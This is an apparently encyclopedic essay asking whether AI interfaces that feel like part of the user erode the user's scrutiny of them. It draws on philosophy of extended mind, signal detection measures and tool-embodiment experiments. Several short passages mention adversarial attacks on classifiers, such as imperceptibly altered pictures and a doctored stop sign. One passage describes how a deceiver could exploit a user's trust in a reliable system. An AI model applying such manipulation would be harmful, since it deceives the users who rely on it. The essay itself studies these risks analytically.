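# Does making AI feel like part of oneself undermine the user's scrutiny of it?

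## What does it mean for a tool to feel like part of oneself, and what counts as scrutiny?

People who use a tool for long enough tend to stop noticing it. A practised typist thinks about the sentence, not the keys, and a driver feels the road through the steering wheel without noticing the wheel. Philosophers have discussed this since the 1920s, and psychologists have since measured parts of it. It matters for AI because people now use AI through things they wear or work in all day, such as earphones, glasses and writing software, and engineers are developing implants that connect directly to the brain. A *self-like interface* is one through which people experience a system's contributions as their own perception, action, memory or thought. The worry is that people rarely double-check what they take to be their own seeing or remembering, so an AI that felt like part of its user could make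 mistakes, or steer her, without much resistance.

Many designers have wanted users not to notice their tools. In *The reappearing tool*, the philosopher Wheeler (2018) describes how interface designers came to associate invisible interfaces with efficiency and visible ones with clumsiness. He argues that some AI should stay noticeable.

In a hypothetical case, a blind woman wears glasses with a camera and a small speaker beside the ear. An AI model names what is in front of her, such as a door, a cup, two people or a kerb. In the first week the voice irritates her, and she tests what it says by reaching out a hand. By the sixth month she no longer notices a voice saying "cup"; she just knows that a cup is there. One morning the glasses identify a bottle of drain cleaner as a water bottle, and she picks it up.

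Several things could explain why she didn't hesitate. Perhaps the voice had become something like a sense, and people don't question their senses. Or perhaps the glasses had been right several thousand times, and she would have trusted a human guide with that record just as readily. Or she may have wondered but had no way to tell, because one plastic bottle feels much like another. Only the first explanation depends on her feeling that the device is part of her.

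### The hammer and the cane

The German philosopher Heidegger argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people ordinarily encounter things as equipment for some job, and only occasionally as objects with properties. He described three ways of encountering equipment, and his best-known example is a hammer.

While the hammering goes well, the carpenter's attention is on the shelf he is building, and the hammer is *ready-to-hand*. Heidegger wrote that a tool has to "withdraw" to be fully ready-to-hand, and that people at work focus on the work and hardly at all on their tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, the carpenter also has no awareness of himself as a subject facing a world of objects, and experiences only the hammering.

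When the hammer's head works loose, the hammer becomes *un-ready-to-hand*. The carpenter now notices it, though still as a hammer, one that won't do its job. Heidegger applied the term to unusable tools, missing tools and things that get in the way. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, compares a driver who adjusts to a slightly weak clutch with a mechanic who has to diagnose a recurring engine fault. He places the cases in between on a scale of intrusion, where a tool is more intrusive the more its user has to think about it.

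Someone who weighs a hammer and records the result sees it as *present-at-hand*, an object with measurable properties, considered apart from its use. A scientist or philosopher might look at it this way.

Heidegger thought that a carpenter absorbed in his work still checks his tools. Skilled use, he wrote, "has its own kind of sight", and people discover that a tool is unusable by working with it rather than by examining it and establishing its properties. Each stroke is therefore a small test of the hammer, and the carpenter can feel a loose head. An AI's errors may not show up through use in this way. Unlike a hammer, an AI can produce false claims, and a false claim may disturb nothing until someone acts on it, as when somebody drinks drain cleaner that was identified as water.

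The disappearance is probably never complete, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cappuccio and Wheeler argued in 2010 that completely smooth use is an ideal. Skilled activity nearly always hits small snags, and people keep a faint background sense of their own bodies moving.

The other standard example is a blind man's cane, which the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty described in 1945. Once the man is used to the cane, he feels the kerb at its tip, rather than feeling pressure on his palm and working out that a kerb is there. Merleau-Ponty thought the same thing happens when a woman keeps the feather on her hat clear of obstacles without calculating, and when a typist's fingers find every letter even though the typist cannot say where the letters are on the keyboard. Wheeler points out that a hammer changes the world, while a cane gives access to it, as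 eyes and ears do. The glasses in the invented case also give access to the world.

Real devices partly support this. From the 1970s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues fitted blind people with a camera that drove a grid of vibrators on the back, belly or thigh. Wheeler reports that after adapting briefly, those who controlled the camera themselves could judge the number, relative size and position of distant objects, and normally no longer felt the vibrations. Some could feel the vibrations again by deliberate effort, but then they stopped perceiving the scene. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that users will monitor their devices, since users of this one could not attend to it and perceive through it at the same time.

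The evidence is thinner for the North Sense, a more recent product that attaches to the chest by piercings and vibrates when the wearer faces magnetic north. Liviu Babitz, of the company that makes it, told the BBC that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations while the device was working, though he had an interest in saying so.

Both devices deliver a signal that the wearer has to interpret, whereas AI glasses deliver the interpretation. Wheeler sees no reason in principle why that should keep a device noticeable, since the brain does so much sorting and inferring without its owner's knowledge, but he treats the question as open. In the earlier paper, he also conceded that an assistant people talk with, like Siri, is much more likely to stay noticeable than information in a head-mounted display. The speaking glasses may therefore be less likely to go unnoticed than the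 comparison with the cane suggests.

Neuroscientists use a narrower term, *tool embodiment*, for cases where the brain treats a tool, in perception and movement, in some of the ways it treats the body. They can look for it in how people move and respond, without relying on what people say about their experience.

### Seeing through a device and seeing into it

This disappearance is called transparency, but people who write about AI policy use the same word for nearly the opposite. *Phenomenal transparency* is a tool's disappearance from the user's attention during smooth, skilled use. *Explanatory transparency* is the degree to which someone can understand how a system works. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart contrast seeing through a technology with seeing into it. They point out that the European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven key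 requirements in 2019 without defining it further.

Either kind can occur without the other, which Wheeler calls a double dissociation. An engineer repairing a faulty pair of the glasses she built understands them completely, and her attention is fixed on them. The woman who wears them doesn't know how the model tells a cup from a jug, and she doesn't notice the glasses. The two can also go together, as they do with a cane, whose user can see how it works and still doesn't notice it in use. So documentation about a model, however good, will not make people notice the model while they use it, and a device that keeps drawing its user's attention does not thereby become easier to understand.

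Andrada and colleagues count insight into how a tool is changing its user as one kind of seeing-into, though people easily overlook it. Heavy use of satellite navigation can change a person's ability to find the way, for better or worse, and the person usually can't tell. If the woman with the glasses has slowly lost the habit of testing with her hand, she may not know that either.

Phenomenal transparency needs a further distinction, which Andrada takes from the philosopher Richard Heersmink in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*. A device has *procedural* transparency when people operate it without thinking about how, and *informational* transparency when they understand what it conveys without effort. Neither requires believing the information. A newspaper reader can turn the pages without thinking about it and understand each sentence at once, yet still think the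 columnist is talking nonsense. So even if a user doesn't notice a device, we need separate evidence to conclude that she doesn't question the information it provides.

### Otto's notebook

One influential theory comes close to taking the step by definition. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued that objects outside the body can literally be part of a person's cognitive machinery. Their principle was that if something in the world does a job everyone would call thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the thinking.

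Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris. A player can rotate a falling shape by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Imagining the rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, and they saw no good reason to count only the imagining as thought.

Their main example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what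 memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. On their view, Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street, so the mistake in his notebook is also a mistake in his beliefs.

Not just any notebook would do. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
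- The information in it is directly available, without difficulty.
- On retrieving the information, he automatically endorses it.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers held that the first three conditions play a crucial role and doubted whether the fourth is necessary. Andrada describes their original "glue and trust" conditions as requiring a resource to be available, easy to access and automatically endorsed. She notes that more thorough later analyses add other dimensions, such as reliability.

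The trust condition is the one that matters here because it builds low scrutiny into the definition. If Otto paused over each entry to ask whether it was right, the notebook would count less clearly as part of his mind. So on this theory, it is partly true by definition that people do not check the tools that have become part of their minds. A researcher who identified extended minds by looking for automatic endorsement would learn nothing new by finding that these people did little checking. The researcher would need to show that one of the other features, such as constant presence or disappearance from attention, leads people to endorse more than they otherwise would.

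Clark has defended the theory by appealing to unreflective use. Critics objected that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street after he looks. Clark replied, in a passage quoted in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind* (Smart, Andrada and Clowes, 2022), that Otto consults the notebook automatically and without conscious deliberation, as Inga does her memory. In a later paper with Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos, quoted by Wheeler, Clark went further and wrote that mind-extending tools should normally by-pass the "epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, careful attention.

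Smart and colleagues argue that phenomenal transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of the mind. One of their reasons is that scientists also ask which parts make up a mechanism in astrophysics and social science, where it would be absurd to require that the parts vanish from anyone's experience. Andrada doubts that skill necessarily brings transparency. She thinks skilled people can keep thinking about and attending to what they do, and that they differ in how they experience both their bodies and their technologies. If she is right, someone could have years of practice with an AI system and still listen to it critically.

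We can find out whether Otto checks his notebook without settling whether it is really part of his mind. Otto wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, so when he endorses one automatically, he is relying on a check he has already made. Clark and Chalmers asked what Otto would believe if somebody had tampered with the notebook, and gave no categorical answer. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the general outlook to current AI systems and presents building hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature. Unlike Otto's entries, a new answer from an AI model is something the user has never examined, so a user who endorses it automatically has not checked it at any point.

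### Four things that "part of me" can mean

When people say that a device feels like part of them, they may mean that they no longer notice it. They may mean that it feels like theirs in the way a hand does. Psychologists call this the *sense of ownership*, and people can have it for a body part, a tool or an idea. They may mean the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing or controlling an action. Or they may only mean that they use the device all the time and would struggle without it.

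Using something without noticing it, feeling that it belongs to us, feeling that we control it and relying on it don't always occur together. People use a hotel doorknob without noticing it or feeling that it belongs to them. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient feels that the leg is hers but not that she kicked it, which is ownership without agency. The driver of a hired digger makes the bucket move but doesn't feel that it is his arm, which is agency without ownership. Many people rely on a weather forecast every morning without feeling anything about it.

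The woman with the glasses might have all four. She doesn't notice the voice, she thinks of its reports as her own perception, she feels that *she* found the cup, and she has worn the glasses every day for six months. If she checks less than she used to, any of these could be the reason. Ownership and agency are closest to what makes an interface feel like part of oneself, while inattention and habit can develop around a device that never felt that way. An experiment that changes how strongly people feel they own a rubber hand, by itself, is weak evidence about how months of reliable service affect their vigilance, and people who follow an automated warning without looking up may feel no ownership at all.

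### Measuring scrutiny

*Scrutiny* here means checking an output and being ready to reject it. Counting the errors a person catches doesn't measure scrutiny, because someone who rejects every output catches every error. Signal detection theory provides a better measure.

Suppose a user sees a series of AI outputs, some wrong and some right, and flags the ones she doubts. Flagging a wrong output is a hit. Flagging a right one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion, that wrong outputs arouse more of it on average, and that in both groups the amounts follow a bell curve of the same width. The user flags an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

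d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. It measures *sensitivity*, how well the user tells wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of how readily she objects. The second, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means more *leniency*, a general reluctance to object, so she lets errors through even when her ability to recognise them is intact.

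Here are three invented users, each of whom sees 20 wrong outputs and 80 right ones.

| User | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Right outputs flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| C | 10 | 28 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

For user A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Their difference is about 1.37, and the negative of half their sum is 0.16.

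B and C each let ten errors through, so they would look equally careless in a study that counted only missed errors. But B can tell good outputs from bad almost exactly as well as A can, and is just reluctant to object. If B became as ready to object as A, B would catch about four more errors and raise about nine more false alarms. C is already nearly as ready to object as A, but can barely tell which outputs are wrong. To catch 14 errors by objecting more often, C would have to flag about 44 of the 80 right outputs. A reminder to speak up might help B, but C needs better evidence, such as a source to check, training, or a second instrument.

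An interface that feels like part of oneself could weaken scrutiny in either way. The woman with the glasses might grow reluctant to doubt what now seems like her own perception, which would raise her c. Or she might stop noticing the cues that used to warn her, such as the bottle's smell or unfamiliar cap, which would lower her d′.

Leniency is not always a fault, either. Counting both missed errors and needless objections, A makes 22 mistakes in the table, B makes 17 and C makes 38. So when four outputs in five are right and a needless objection is as bad as a missed error, B, who is reluctant to object, does better than A. A does better only if a missed error is more than two and a quarter times as bad as a needless objection. Missing an error about a bottle of drain cleaner is obviously that bad, but missing a misnamed cup may not be, and a wearer who stopped to test every cup would have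 little use for the glasses.

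## Does the argument that unnoticed tools escape scrutiny succeed?

Wheeler wants some AI to stay noticeable because AI can make mistakes its users would never expect. His main example is a 2013 experiment in which Szegedy and colleagues took a neural network that had learnt to sort pictures into cars and non-cars. They altered car pictures it had classified correctly, so slightly that the changes were invisible to the naked eye, and the network classified the altered pictures as non-cars. Designers can add such *adversarial examples* to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, because the lump tends to reappear somewhere else. He concludes that these networks sometimes categorise the world differently from their users.

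In his later paper, Wheeler applies this to a supermarket trolley. The real iCart had a display in its handle that showed which of three health categories a product fell into, and it changed how people shopped. Wheeler imagines a newer version in which a deep learning network assigns the categories and the handle shows them as colours. Suppose the network rates a sugary breakfast cereal as healthy. A shopper who has used the trolley for months sees green and puts the cereal in. She no longer thinks about the ratings, though she would have disagreed with this one if she had.

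Put together from the two papers, Wheeler's argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems sometimes classify things differently from the people who use them.
2. When people use a tool skilfully and nothing goes wrong, they stop noticing it, and this can happen with AI tools too.
3. So an AI system's differing classifications can guide what people do without their noticing, at least until it is too late to put things right.
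4. If a device that people use in this way becomes part of their minds, its classifications become part of what they unconsciously believe.

Wheeler admits that the trolley isn't frightening, since the shopper only ends up with a few unhealthy snacks. He worries more about devices that classify situations and people. James Kozloski at IBM has patented a "cognitive assistant" that would monitor its owner, learn the patterns of her life and predict what information she needs. Wheeler thinks that if it displayed this information in front of her eyes, she might act on it without noticing that it came from outside. If it tended to classify some kinds of people as threatening, she might start avoiding them without knowing why. Other people could then judge her for this as they would for any other unconscious prejudice, if the device were part of her mind.

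It is hard to deny that AI systems sometimes classify things differently from their users. Adversarial pictures are not the best evidence for this, because someone has to design them to fool a network, but Wheeler also gives an example without an attacker. In *Evolving Sonic Environment*, an experimental building project by Haque and Davis, a network of simple sound-sensing units adapted to the way people moved around a room. It often formed categories that a human observer would not necessarily have used.

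But when the system disagrees with the user, the system may be right. Wheeler acknowledges that deep learning systems outperform human experts in many fields. The cereal may be healthier than the shopper thinks, and if she noticed every disagreement and always sided with herself, she might eat less healthily.

It is more doubtful that failing to notice a tool leads users to miss its errors. A second shopper might look at the green light, remember that a network produced it and wonder whether it is right. Unless she reads the ingredients or knows something about cereal, she is no more likely than the first shopper to catch the mistake. Noticing the device gives her an opportunity to check, but she also needs something to check against. The network can't easily supply this, because often nobody knows why a trained network classifies things as it does, and Wheeler doubts that an interface could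 present its reasoning in a way users could evaluate. So users who stop noticing a device lose an opportunity to check it, and how much this matters depends on what they could have done with that opportunity.

Wheeler's argument also does not show how often this happens. Szegedy and colleagues tested networks, not the people who use them, and nobody has built the imagined trolley and watched shoppers use it.

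### The case for letting tools past the gate

Some philosophers want the best tools to escape attention. In *New humans?*, Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018) argue that people can know things by means of technology that has become part of their minds. In the passage about "epistemic gatekeepers", which Wheeler quotes, they compare the mind to a party that the best additions should be able to join without constantly having to prove they were invited.

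This has some merit. Someone who verified every memory before acting on it would hardly get anything done, and a device that needed checking at every use would do less for its owner than her memory does. According to Wheeler, the three philosophers also took the peculiarities of AI into account, pointing out that deep networks learn ways of solving problems that their own developers can't follow.

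Clark had already described this difficulty as a dilemma in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*. The better a device works as part of its owner's mind, the harder it is for the owner to evaluate it skilfully, because people don't ordinarily examine their own memory as a process.

Clark responds that the brain does some checking without the person's awareness. He draws on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and gives more weight to signals it estimates to be reliable. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with someone crossing a busy city road, whose brain gives more weight to approaching buses and less to billboards and chattering tourists. If brains treat devices in the same way, a person could gradually come to rely less on a bad device without consciously examining it.

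This is an alternative to Wheeler's view because it allows for scrutiny without attention. But it works only for errors that surprise the brain, such as when the glasses miss a door. A green light above a sugary cereal is also an error, but it won't surprise the shopper, who expected a colour and saw one.

Clark ended that paper by asking what we can still reasonably expect people themselves to do. Ten years later, in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he argued that recognising our hybrid nature should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right that people will always build tools into their thinking, keeping AI at a distance is unlikely to work well as a general policy, and people will have to get better at judging which systems to trust and when.

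### EarSpeak

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, try to show how people could do this while still using AI smoothly. They imagine a device called EarSpeak, which names nearby objects through an earpiece, much like the glasses in the earlier example. In their example, Saira, who is blind, has used it for a year and no longer notices it describing things. They concede that nobody knows how much people must attend to speech to understand it. If people must attend to its source, a talking device could never go completely unnoticed, and the example would need a device that works by touch.

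They first reply to Wheeler that people seldom stop noticing a tool that keeps failing. Suppose the earliest version of EarSpeak often stayed silent at closed doors, so its users walked into them, and many went on using their canes. One user, Amna, could never tell whether silence meant a clear path, so she had to pay constant attention and eventually returned the device.

In another version of the story, Amna can't return EarSpeak. She decides to believe it when it names something and to conclude nothing when it is silent. At first this takes effort, but eventually she does it without thinking. Naeem and Hauser hold that what matters is that she now uses the device reliably, even though the device itself is still unreliable.

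Frequent failure keeps a tool noticeable only if its users can tell when it fails, so this reply works well for doors but less well for the trolley. People who walk into a door know at once that something went wrong, and they remember it. The trolley could misjudge a tenth of the products in the shop without anyone noticing.

Naeem and Hauser also argue that people can inspect a tool they normally use without noticing it. Suppose EarSpeak develops a fault that makes Saira bump into tables. She is a computer engineer, so she studies its code and data and finds the cause. She could even use EarSpeak to read the results of her analysis.

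In the companion paper *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, Naeem argues that someone can use a thing smoothly and examine it at the same time. A scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor is thinking about her brain while still thinking *with* it as effortlessly as before. Someone who perceives a room through a camera and a vibrating pad can use them to perceive the camera itself in a mirror. Naeem's test is whether people need to think about a thing's properties in order to use it. They pass if they don't need to, even if they are fully aware of the thing.

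So Wheeler is too hasty if he infers that people can't examine what they use smoothly. But Saira looked at the code because she kept bumping into tables, and otherwise she would have had no particular reason to look. Examining a device is also different from checking what it has just reported. The person at the mirror sees the camera, but she doesn't learn from this whether the chair behind her is really there. And if Saira relies on EarSpeak to read a report about EarSpeak's faults, those faults may affect the reading.

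### Two routes to noticing a failure

Naeem and Hauser's most important reply draws on *epistemic integration*, an idea from the theory of knowledge. It means relying on a belief-forming process in such a way that one would notice if it became unreliable. If Saira is standing in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and EarSpeak doesn't mention it, the silence conflicts with what she knows, and she suddenly notices the device as something that has failed. People can become aware of their eyes in the same way. Someone who glimpses a lion in a dark city street, for example, dismisses it and realises that it is too dark to see properly.

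They distinguish this from *metaphysical* integration, in which a device becomes part of the mind. In these terms, Wheeler fears that people will integrate AI metaphysically but not epistemically, so that it forms their beliefs but nothing warns them when it fails.

People can achieve epistemic integration by two routes. On the *reflective* route, they learn why a process is reliable and when it isn't. Saira reads about EarSpeak's training data, its updates and its behaviour in different conditions. After long use she stops noticing the device, but she remembers what she learnt and can recognise when something is wrong. This route is difficult with neural networks, because even the engineers who build one may not know why it is reliable, or in which situations.

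On the *non-reflective* route, the user needs no theory of how the device works. She uses it for a long time to form many different beliefs, which feed into her other beliefs and plans. If the device goes wrong, the beliefs it produces start to clash with the rest, and she senses that something is off. The drawback, according to Naeem and Hauser, is that this route usually takes much longer than the other, and the user has little defence until it is complete.

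They also mention a more passive form of integration, suggested by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a process could qualify largely because it had produced many true beliefs over time. They set it aside because it wouldn't enable anyone to notice a failure. A long record of success with an AI system is therefore not enough for integration. An outsider may find it hard to tell a user who would notice if the system went wrong from one who has just been lucky so far.

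On either route, a *defeater* alerts people. This is a belief that counts against a claim or its source. A *rebutting* defeater counts against the claim. In one of Naeem and Hauser's examples, a cardiologist has used a surgical AI for years when it recommends cutting an important vein. She was trained to treat that vein with great care, so she suspects the AI. An *undercutting* defeater counts against the source. If a calculator's screen flickers, its owner has a reason to distrust the answer, even if she doesn't know what it should be.

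Rough knowledge can also help a user notice a wrong answer. Faiza, who is not a marine biologist, asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. If it answered "directly from the sun", she would know this was wrong because the deep sea is dark.

Naeem and Hauser's account explains why the second shopper, who attended to the green light, was no better off than the first: she had no defeater. It also explains how someone who pays no attention to her device could still catch an error, because a strong enough clash with what she knows will draw her attention to it. In this respect it is better than Wheeler's account. Invented cases can't establish whether people actually develop this sensitivity to AI systems, or how long it takes them.

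### Errors that contradict nothing

Faiza's chatbot might instead have told her that deep-sea creatures get their energy by eating certain rocks. This is wrong too, but nothing she knows rules it out. Naeem and Hauser give several cases of this kind. EarSpeak might miss one table in a hundred, or call tables desks. Someone might alter a stop sign in a way that people don't notice but that makes an AI system read it as a right-of-way sign. A driver approaching a junction expects either sign about equally, so the wrong reading doesn't surprise her.

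They partly agree with Wheeler, accepting that users won't detect some errors during smooth use and that an AI prone to enough of these errors should stay noticeable.

They also argue that rare errors don't make a process unreliable, and that someone who relies on a generally reliable process can be forming her beliefs responsibly even when one of them is false. We make it illegal to remove stop signs rather than expecting drivers to notice when someone has removed one. They argue that laws and customs should similarly protect the surroundings in which people use AI.

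This is a sensible view of blame, and probably of law too, but it addresses whether people are at fault for missing errors, not whether they catch them. The driver who trusts a reliable system may have done nothing wrong and still drive into the junction. Epistemic integration concerns the process as a whole, so a user who would notice if EarSpeak began missing every third table counts as integrated even if she never notices when it misses one in a hundred. Hits and false alarms measure scrutiny of individual outputs, so someone could be well integrated with a tool and still scrutinize its outputs badly.

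People are also most likely to ask an AI system about things they don't know. Faiza has only one fact about the deep sea, so she is less able to catch a bad answer than the cardiologist, who has years of training, is to catch a bad recommendation. Long use may also weaken the knowledge that people do have. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question it when all seems well. She has become very good at getting around the city, but without the app she would have almost no ability to find her way. A driver who learnt the streets first would have a rebutting defeater for a bad route, but this driver has little knowledge of her own to judge the route by.

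Naeem and Hauser describe a non-reflective route by which long use makes people more sensitive to failure. The taxi driver example suggests that long use can also remove what people need to recognise a failure. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the task. People who use EarSpeak keep touching tables and doors, which gives them a way to notice its errors, whereas someone who always follows a navigation app may never find out that another road was quicker.

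More reliable AI could make errors harder to catch. Naeem and Hauser observe that users who don't meet enough clear failures will struggle to find a pattern in them, and the better a system is, the fewer failures they meet. In an invented example, two people each get 50 answers a day from an AI system. One system is wrong once in 100 answers and the other once in 10,000. In both cases a fifth of the errors are obvious, for instance because the user bumps into something. The first person would meet about 37 obvious errors a year, and the second about one every three years.

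| | Wrong once in 100 | Wrong once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a year | about 183 | about 2 |
| Errors that reveal themselves | about 37 a year | about one every three years |
| Errors that don't | about 146 a year | one or two a year |

With 37 examples a year, the first user may well learn that her system has trouble with, say, bottles in poor light. The second user will learn almost nothing about what kinds of mistakes her system makes, so she has little chance to develop sensitivity in the sense introduced earlier.

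She also has good reason to be more lenient. Suppose both users notice a faint odd smell, which is 20 times as likely when a bottle has been misnamed as when it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the first user should now put the chance that the answer is wrong at about 17%, and the second at about 0.2%. Stopping to check makes sense for the first user in most situations, but for the second only when a mistake would be very serious, as it would be with drain cleaner.

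In ordinary use, the more reliable system is still safer, although its user is worse at checking it. Even if the second user caught no errors, she would miss about two a year, compared with the first user's 146. Her missed errors would have to be about 80 times as harmful on average before she was worse off, which could happen if people gave reliable systems far more dangerous jobs.

Manipulation is different because the calculation assumes that errors occur by chance. Someone who wants to deceive a particular user can choose when to do it, so a low error rate doesn't protect her. It may even help the deceiver, since the user stopped checking after thousands of correct answers. Naeem and Hauser say that systems open to adversarial attack may work reliably across a wide range of inputs, and they take this as a reason not to make every such system noticeable. But an attack would also be hardest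 for the user to spot in a system that is usually reliable.

### If the device is part of the mind

Philosophers disagree about whether a tool has to disappear from attention before it can become part of someone's mind. Wheeler treats this as a requirement, though in *The reappearing tool* he presents it as a starting point and does not try to defend it. He therefore says that minds grow and shrink, so a device can be part of someone's mind while she uses it smoothly and stop being part of it when it breaks.

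Smart and colleagues reject the requirement that a tool must disappear from its user's attention to count as part of the user's mind. They note that some researchers think spiders have extended minds, though nobody can find out whether tools disappear from a spider's attention. They also ask us to imagine Otto behaving exactly as in the original story but having no conscious experience. We would still predict his movements by saying that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street. They argue that if his experience makes no difference to this prediction, the notebook's disappearance from his attention can't be what makes the belief his.

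They also have an answer to Wheeler's shrinking minds. When a pen breaks in the middle of a long multiplication, the person notices the pen, and it stops being part of the calculation. The break causes both, so her noticing the pen isn't what removes it from the calculation.

Naeem defends the requirement with the example of the camera and vibrating pad. Beginners feel the vibrations and infer that there is a chair ahead, while practised users perceive only the chair. For practised users, the device has moved to their side of the boundary between themselves and the world, and Naeem argues that only what is on that side can be part of a mind.

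Tetris is a difficult case for this view because players seem to think by rotating the shapes on the screen while looking straight at them. Naeem replies that players do two things. They rotate a shape to see how it would look, which may not require attention to the shape as an object, and they fit it into a gap, which does. Only the rotation would be extended thinking. This reply is consistent with the requirement that extended thinking not involve attending to the tool as an object, but Naeem acknowledges that the claim about what players attend to needs support from further experiments.

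Wheeler's worry about scrutiny holds whichever side is right, because he needs the extended mind only for the claim that an AI's classifications become the user's own beliefs. The shopper takes the cereal home whether or not the trolley is part of her mind. If Naeem is right, a user can use any AI that is part of her mind without thinking about it, so the warning applies to all such systems. If Smart and colleagues are right, she could closely monitor an AI that was part of her mind, but she could also fail to notice one that wasn't.

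Smart and colleagues even agree that smooth use discourages checking. They suggest that philosophers value smooth use in Otto's case because it makes him less likely to question his notebook. If he often questioned the entries, he might not act on them, and we could no longer infer his beliefs from the notebook.

The dispute does matter for responsibility, since it affects whether a mistake counts as the user's own. Telakivi and colleagues imagine a young athlete with ADHD whose AI smartwatch warns him when an anxiety attack is coming, so that he stops bullying his teammates. How much credit he deserves may depend on whether the watch is part of him. But they point out that his agency depends on the watch whether or not it is part of him. Finding out whether he is in control or the watch is manipulating him requires looking at how it affects his decisions.

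### Homes with no interface

The trolley at least has a display, and EarSpeak has a voice. White and colleagues discuss *ambient smart environments*, homes or classrooms full of connected sensors and software that learn about the people inside and act without being asked. Their example is Utto, a man who works from home and suffers from stress. His house tracks his body and behaviour, predicts dips in his energy and rearranges his tasks around them. When he is concentrating, it slows his incoming email or holds back non-urgent messages. It makes frivolous online spending more awkward, and on bad days it changes the rhythm and colour of the lighting to alter his mood.

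White and colleagues find that the usual tests for an extended mind fit this house badly, because Otto has to open his notebook while Utto doesn't have to do anything. The paper calls such environments potentially exemplary cases of transparent technology, but notes that philosophers normally apply "transparent" to tools that people use deliberately. Wheeler's carpenter stops noticing the hammer because he has become skilled with it. Utto has acquired no such skill, and doesn't notice the house working because it acts before he does, changing which options stand out to him.

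In Utto's case, it is hard to say what scrutiny would be. A user can flag a wrong answer, but Utto would have to flag an email that never reached him. Naeem and Hauser's defeaters don't help much either, since if he thinks he is having a quiet afternoon, nothing he knows contradicts this. He could distrust the whole system, but he has little to judge it by, because much of its value lies in finding causes of stress and illness that he could never have traced himself.

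White and colleagues think people could reasonably trust such a house with predictable jobs, such as drafting unimportant emails. They see more difficulty when the house deliberately surprises its occupant, for instance to break up the routines that can prolong depression. They compare this to Otto letting a well-meaning friend make occasional changes to his notebook. They also warn that a perfectly predictable house could do harm by catering to its occupant's worse preferences. On the whole, they regard these environments as extensions of people's ability to keep themselves well.

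Utto doesn't have to feel that the house is part of him, just as people don't feel that a thermostat is part of them. But if the house predicts that he will have the energy to write a report at eleven, and moves it to the top of his list then, he may well feel that starting it was his own idea.

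## What do experiments show about tools felt as part of the body?

Nobody has tested Wheeler's trolley with shoppers, but neuroscientists have experimented with simpler tools for about thirty years. They have given rakes to monkeys, and grabbers, rods, canes and computer mice to people. To find out whether the brain treats these tools like parts of the body, they have recorded from neurones, filmed reaching movements, tested the sense of touch and asked people how the tool feels. The results don't always agree.

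### Rakes and grabbers

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys. For *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996) trained macaques to pull in distant objects with a rake. They recorded from a part of the brain where signals from touch and vision meet, and found many neurones that responded both to touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. While the monkeys used the rake, these neurones' visual receptive fields (the regions in which a sight activates them) changed to include the rake's whole length, or all the space the monkeys could now reach.

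Japanese macaques don't normally use tools in the wild. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, a later account of the work, reports that training them took two weeks. Once a monkey had learnt to use a tool, the fields could change quickly. The review *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* reports that the expansion faded when the monkey went back to fetching food by hand.

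Iriki and colleagues thought that the brain had incorporated the rake into its *body schema*, the unconscious model of the body that guides movement. In *Tool-use*, Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016) suggest that the neurones may instead represent nearby space, since they came to cover the space within the monkey's new reach. Similarly, a driver needs to know how much room there is in front of the bumper but doesn't have to think of the bumper as part of their body.

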